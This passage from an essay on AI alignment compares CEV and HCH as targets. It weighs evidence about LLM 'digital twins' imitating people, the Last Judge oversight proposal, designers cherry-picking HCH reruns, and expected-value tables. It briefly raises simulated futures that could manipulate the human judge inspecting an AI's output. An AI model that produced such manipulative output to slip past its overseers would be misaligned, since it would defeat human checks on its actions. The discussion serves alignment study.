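The twins were better at ranking people than at matching their answers. Suppose one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 out of 7 and another rates theirs at 4. A model with demographics might guess 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins get the order right, but each guess is still off by one point. Even with this advantage in ranking, the correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20 across the 164 outcomes. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, and the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Claude Opus 5.5 might, but its results on the General Social Survey aren't enough to assume so, because that survey's questions are much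 more familiar.

For CEV, the most worrying error is that twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. An AI that built CEV from such models would find agreement that doesn't exist among the real people and might act on it. If half of humanity opposed factory farming and half didn't care, the models might all mildly oppose it. Park and colleagues found that using interviews and survey answers together restored 57% of the missing variation, a large improvement that still leaves much false agreement. Peng and colleagues' twins were also more accurate for richer, better-educated and politically moderate people, so giving each twin an equal vote would not represent everyone equally well.

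HCH is more exposed to a different error. The twins trusted technology more than the people they imitated did. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. If H's imitation had the same bias, it would be too quick to approve a plan that gave more power to machines. The twins also knew more and reasoned better than the people they imitated. In HCH this would still be an error, because the designers chose H for H's own judgment and would instead get a mix of H's judgment and the model's, without knowing which was which.

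*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's personality scores and found that when the average error was low, it was often because the models guessed close to the population average, with a few exceptions, mostly from GPT-4. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites research in which training a language model to be an assistant made it less like people. Giving such an assistant a persona didn't improve its predictions of individuals. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a capable system and one that imitates H faithfully, or train a separate model for each purpose.

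CEV may not need such accurate models of individuals. Yudkowsky guessed that even very rough models of modern people might be enough to predict some of what humanity as a whole would want. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found that a model small enough for a laptop could predict fairly well how groups of Europeans would answer new questions from survey series it had trained on. On average, 4.5% of a group would have had to change their answers to match the prediction. Assuming that each group answered like its whole country gave an error of 5.6%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing how the whole country answered.

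Pollsters can check those predictions because they concern what people think now, but nobody can poll the extrapolated population. Averaging over billions of people also removes only the errors that differ between models. If every model is biased toward trusting technology too much, humanity's extrapolated volition will have the same bias.

### The Last Judge

Even if nobody can test CEV's output in advance, someone could inspect it before the AI acts. Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw.

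The explosives are there because people would be tempted to correct results they dislike. An ancient Greek who looked at the output of a perfectly good CEV would be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and would want to put them back. Once people start making such corrections, they are imposing their own values again, which defeats the purpose of CEV. But if nobody looked at the output, nobody could catch a fatal technical error. The judge's single bit is a compromise that can prevent a disaster but can't be used to add battles to the future.

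Yudkowsky expected even a good future to shock people today, so the judge would face hard cases. In one of his examples, extrapolated humanity gives infants private universes in which they never become ordinary people, and the judge sees both weeping parents and wise philosophical arguments for the policy. Yudkowsky strongly doubted that humanity would choose this, but he also thought he would get some such questions wrong.

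A cautious judge could reduce the risk of a horrible future while stopping more good futures than bad ones. Suppose 10 out of every 100 outcomes are horrible. The judge stops nine of those, and also stops 36 of the 90 good ones because they look shocking. Only one of the 55 that go ahead is horrible, so the judge has cut the risk from 10% to about 2%, even though four out of five refusals were mistakes.

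Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a refusal does. Yudkowsky argued that until the AI is irrevocably in motion, anyone can say no and leave humanity no worse off. That holds if the project can safely try again, but not if a less careful project is a month behind or the designers have used up the few attempts they allowed themselves.

The judge also needs protection from the simulated future, which Arbital warns could contain things that hack the mind of anyone who looks at them. A summary would be safer, but the AI would have to write it, so the judge would be relying on the system being inspected.

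In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that adding a judge does not make choosing a target less urgent. Nobody has a reliable way to tell a good target from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction if engineers hit it exactly. A judge might catch a bad target, but a project could leave the judge out or set it up badly. Cederborg adds on his forum profile that the flaw he found in CEV's bargaining rules went unnoticed for over a decade. Those rules were short and public, and a judge would have much less time to understand an entire future.

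Yudkowsky wanted more than a judge's approval. He would not start the AI until it was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether an AI like itself worked sensibly. He had not developed his theory far enough to know whether a Last Judge would still be necessary. Researchers could test his condition by planting errors in draft versions of CEV and seeing whether the AI finds more of them than the programmers do. Before Cederborg published the lottery, it would have worked well as one of these errors.

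Designers using HCH would still be tempted to override results. Suppose they enjoy meat and HCH recommends a ban on factory farming. They could blame the wording, choose another base person and run HCH again. If each possible base person has a 30% chance of opposing the ban, trying five gives them an 83% chance of finding one who does. Running HCH again is much easier than restarting CEV, so they might not feel they were cheating. To prevent this, they would have to commit to a person, a wording and a budget before seeing any answers.

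HCH makes it easier to justify rejecting an answer. CEV's Last Judge sees a future and has to decide whether it is horrible or only unfamiliar. Someone reading HCH's answer can ask why, follow the reasons down the tree and perhaps find a copy who confused the number of farms with the number of animals. Fixing that mistake doesn't impose the reader's values on anyone. This works best for factual errors in a tree small enough to search. In a tree of a billion copies, readers would have to choose which branches to inspect, and they would look hardest at the ones that led to answers they disliked.

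People can object to a bad answer from HCH only if they are reading the answers. If an AI consulted HCH thousands of times a second to decide what to do next, nobody would have time to object. Its builders would have to either trust the whole system or stop it, as CEV's builders would.

### When the harder target is the better bet

A designer might accept a higher risk of failure with CEV because success would be worth more. Suppose that a correctly specified CEV is worth 1, a correctly specified HCH is worth 0.8 because of the human flaws it keeps, and failure is worth 0 in both cases. Let c be the chance that designers specify CEV correctly and h the chance that they specify HCH correctly. CEV is the better bet if

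c > 0.8h.

If h is 50% and we give HCH an illustrative value of 0.8, CEV needs a chance of more than 40%. Someone who thinks HCH would preserve a terrible prejudice might value it at 0.3, and CEV would then need a chance of more than 15%.

This gives some idea of how carefully designers would have to define CEV's five extra items. If they do equally well on everything else, c is greater than 0.8h when they get all five right more than 80% of the time. If the five are equally hard and independent, they must get each one right about 95.6% of the time, because 0.956⁵ ≈ 0.8. That accuracy seems optimistic for a phrase like "knew more". But if CEV repaired four out of five of its designers' mistakes, they could get each item wrong 20% of the time and the final error rate per item would be 4%, which is just low enough.

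Correctable mistakes change the comparison a lot. Suppose h is still 50%, and people notice and fix 60% of the mistakes in HCH because they can test small trees and read the answers. HCH is then worth

0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.64.

If CEV has a chance c of being right the first time, and people or the procedure itself fix only 10% of its mistakes, it is worth c + 0.1 × (1 − c). That is greater than HCH's 0.64 only when c is above 60%, so CEV would need a better chance than HCH of being right the first time, even though it is much harder to write. If 60% of CEV's mistakes could be fixed, as with HCH, c would only have to be above 10%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether Yudkowsky is right that a flawed first procedure can lead to a good one.

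Failures can also be worse than a future with nothing in it, which is worth 0. They could average −1 even if 99 in 100 were worth 0, because the other could be a hell worth −100.

| If HCH has a 50% chance of being right | Chance CEV needs to be the better bet |
|---|---|
| Failure is worth 0 for both | 40% |
| People fix 60% of HCH's mistakes and 10% of CEV's | 60% |
| People fix 60% of the mistakes in both | 10% |
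| Failure is worth −1 for both | 45% |
| Failure is worth 0 for HCH and −1 for CEV | 70% |
| Failure is worth 0 for HCH and −10 for CEV | 95% |

The last two rows fit a project that uses HCH only for advice, which people can ignore, and gives CEV control of the future, but not a comparison between two autonomous systems. An unsupervised AI that followed a hateful base person could be at least as bad as one that followed the spoilers, and it would not need any negotiations.

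If success is worth 0.8 for HCH and 1 for CEV, and failure is worth −1 for both, an HCH with a 50% chance of being right is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1. CEV with a 46% chance of being right is worth slightly more, at 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08. A designer with those odds should build neither if they can wait and waiting is worth more than an empty future.
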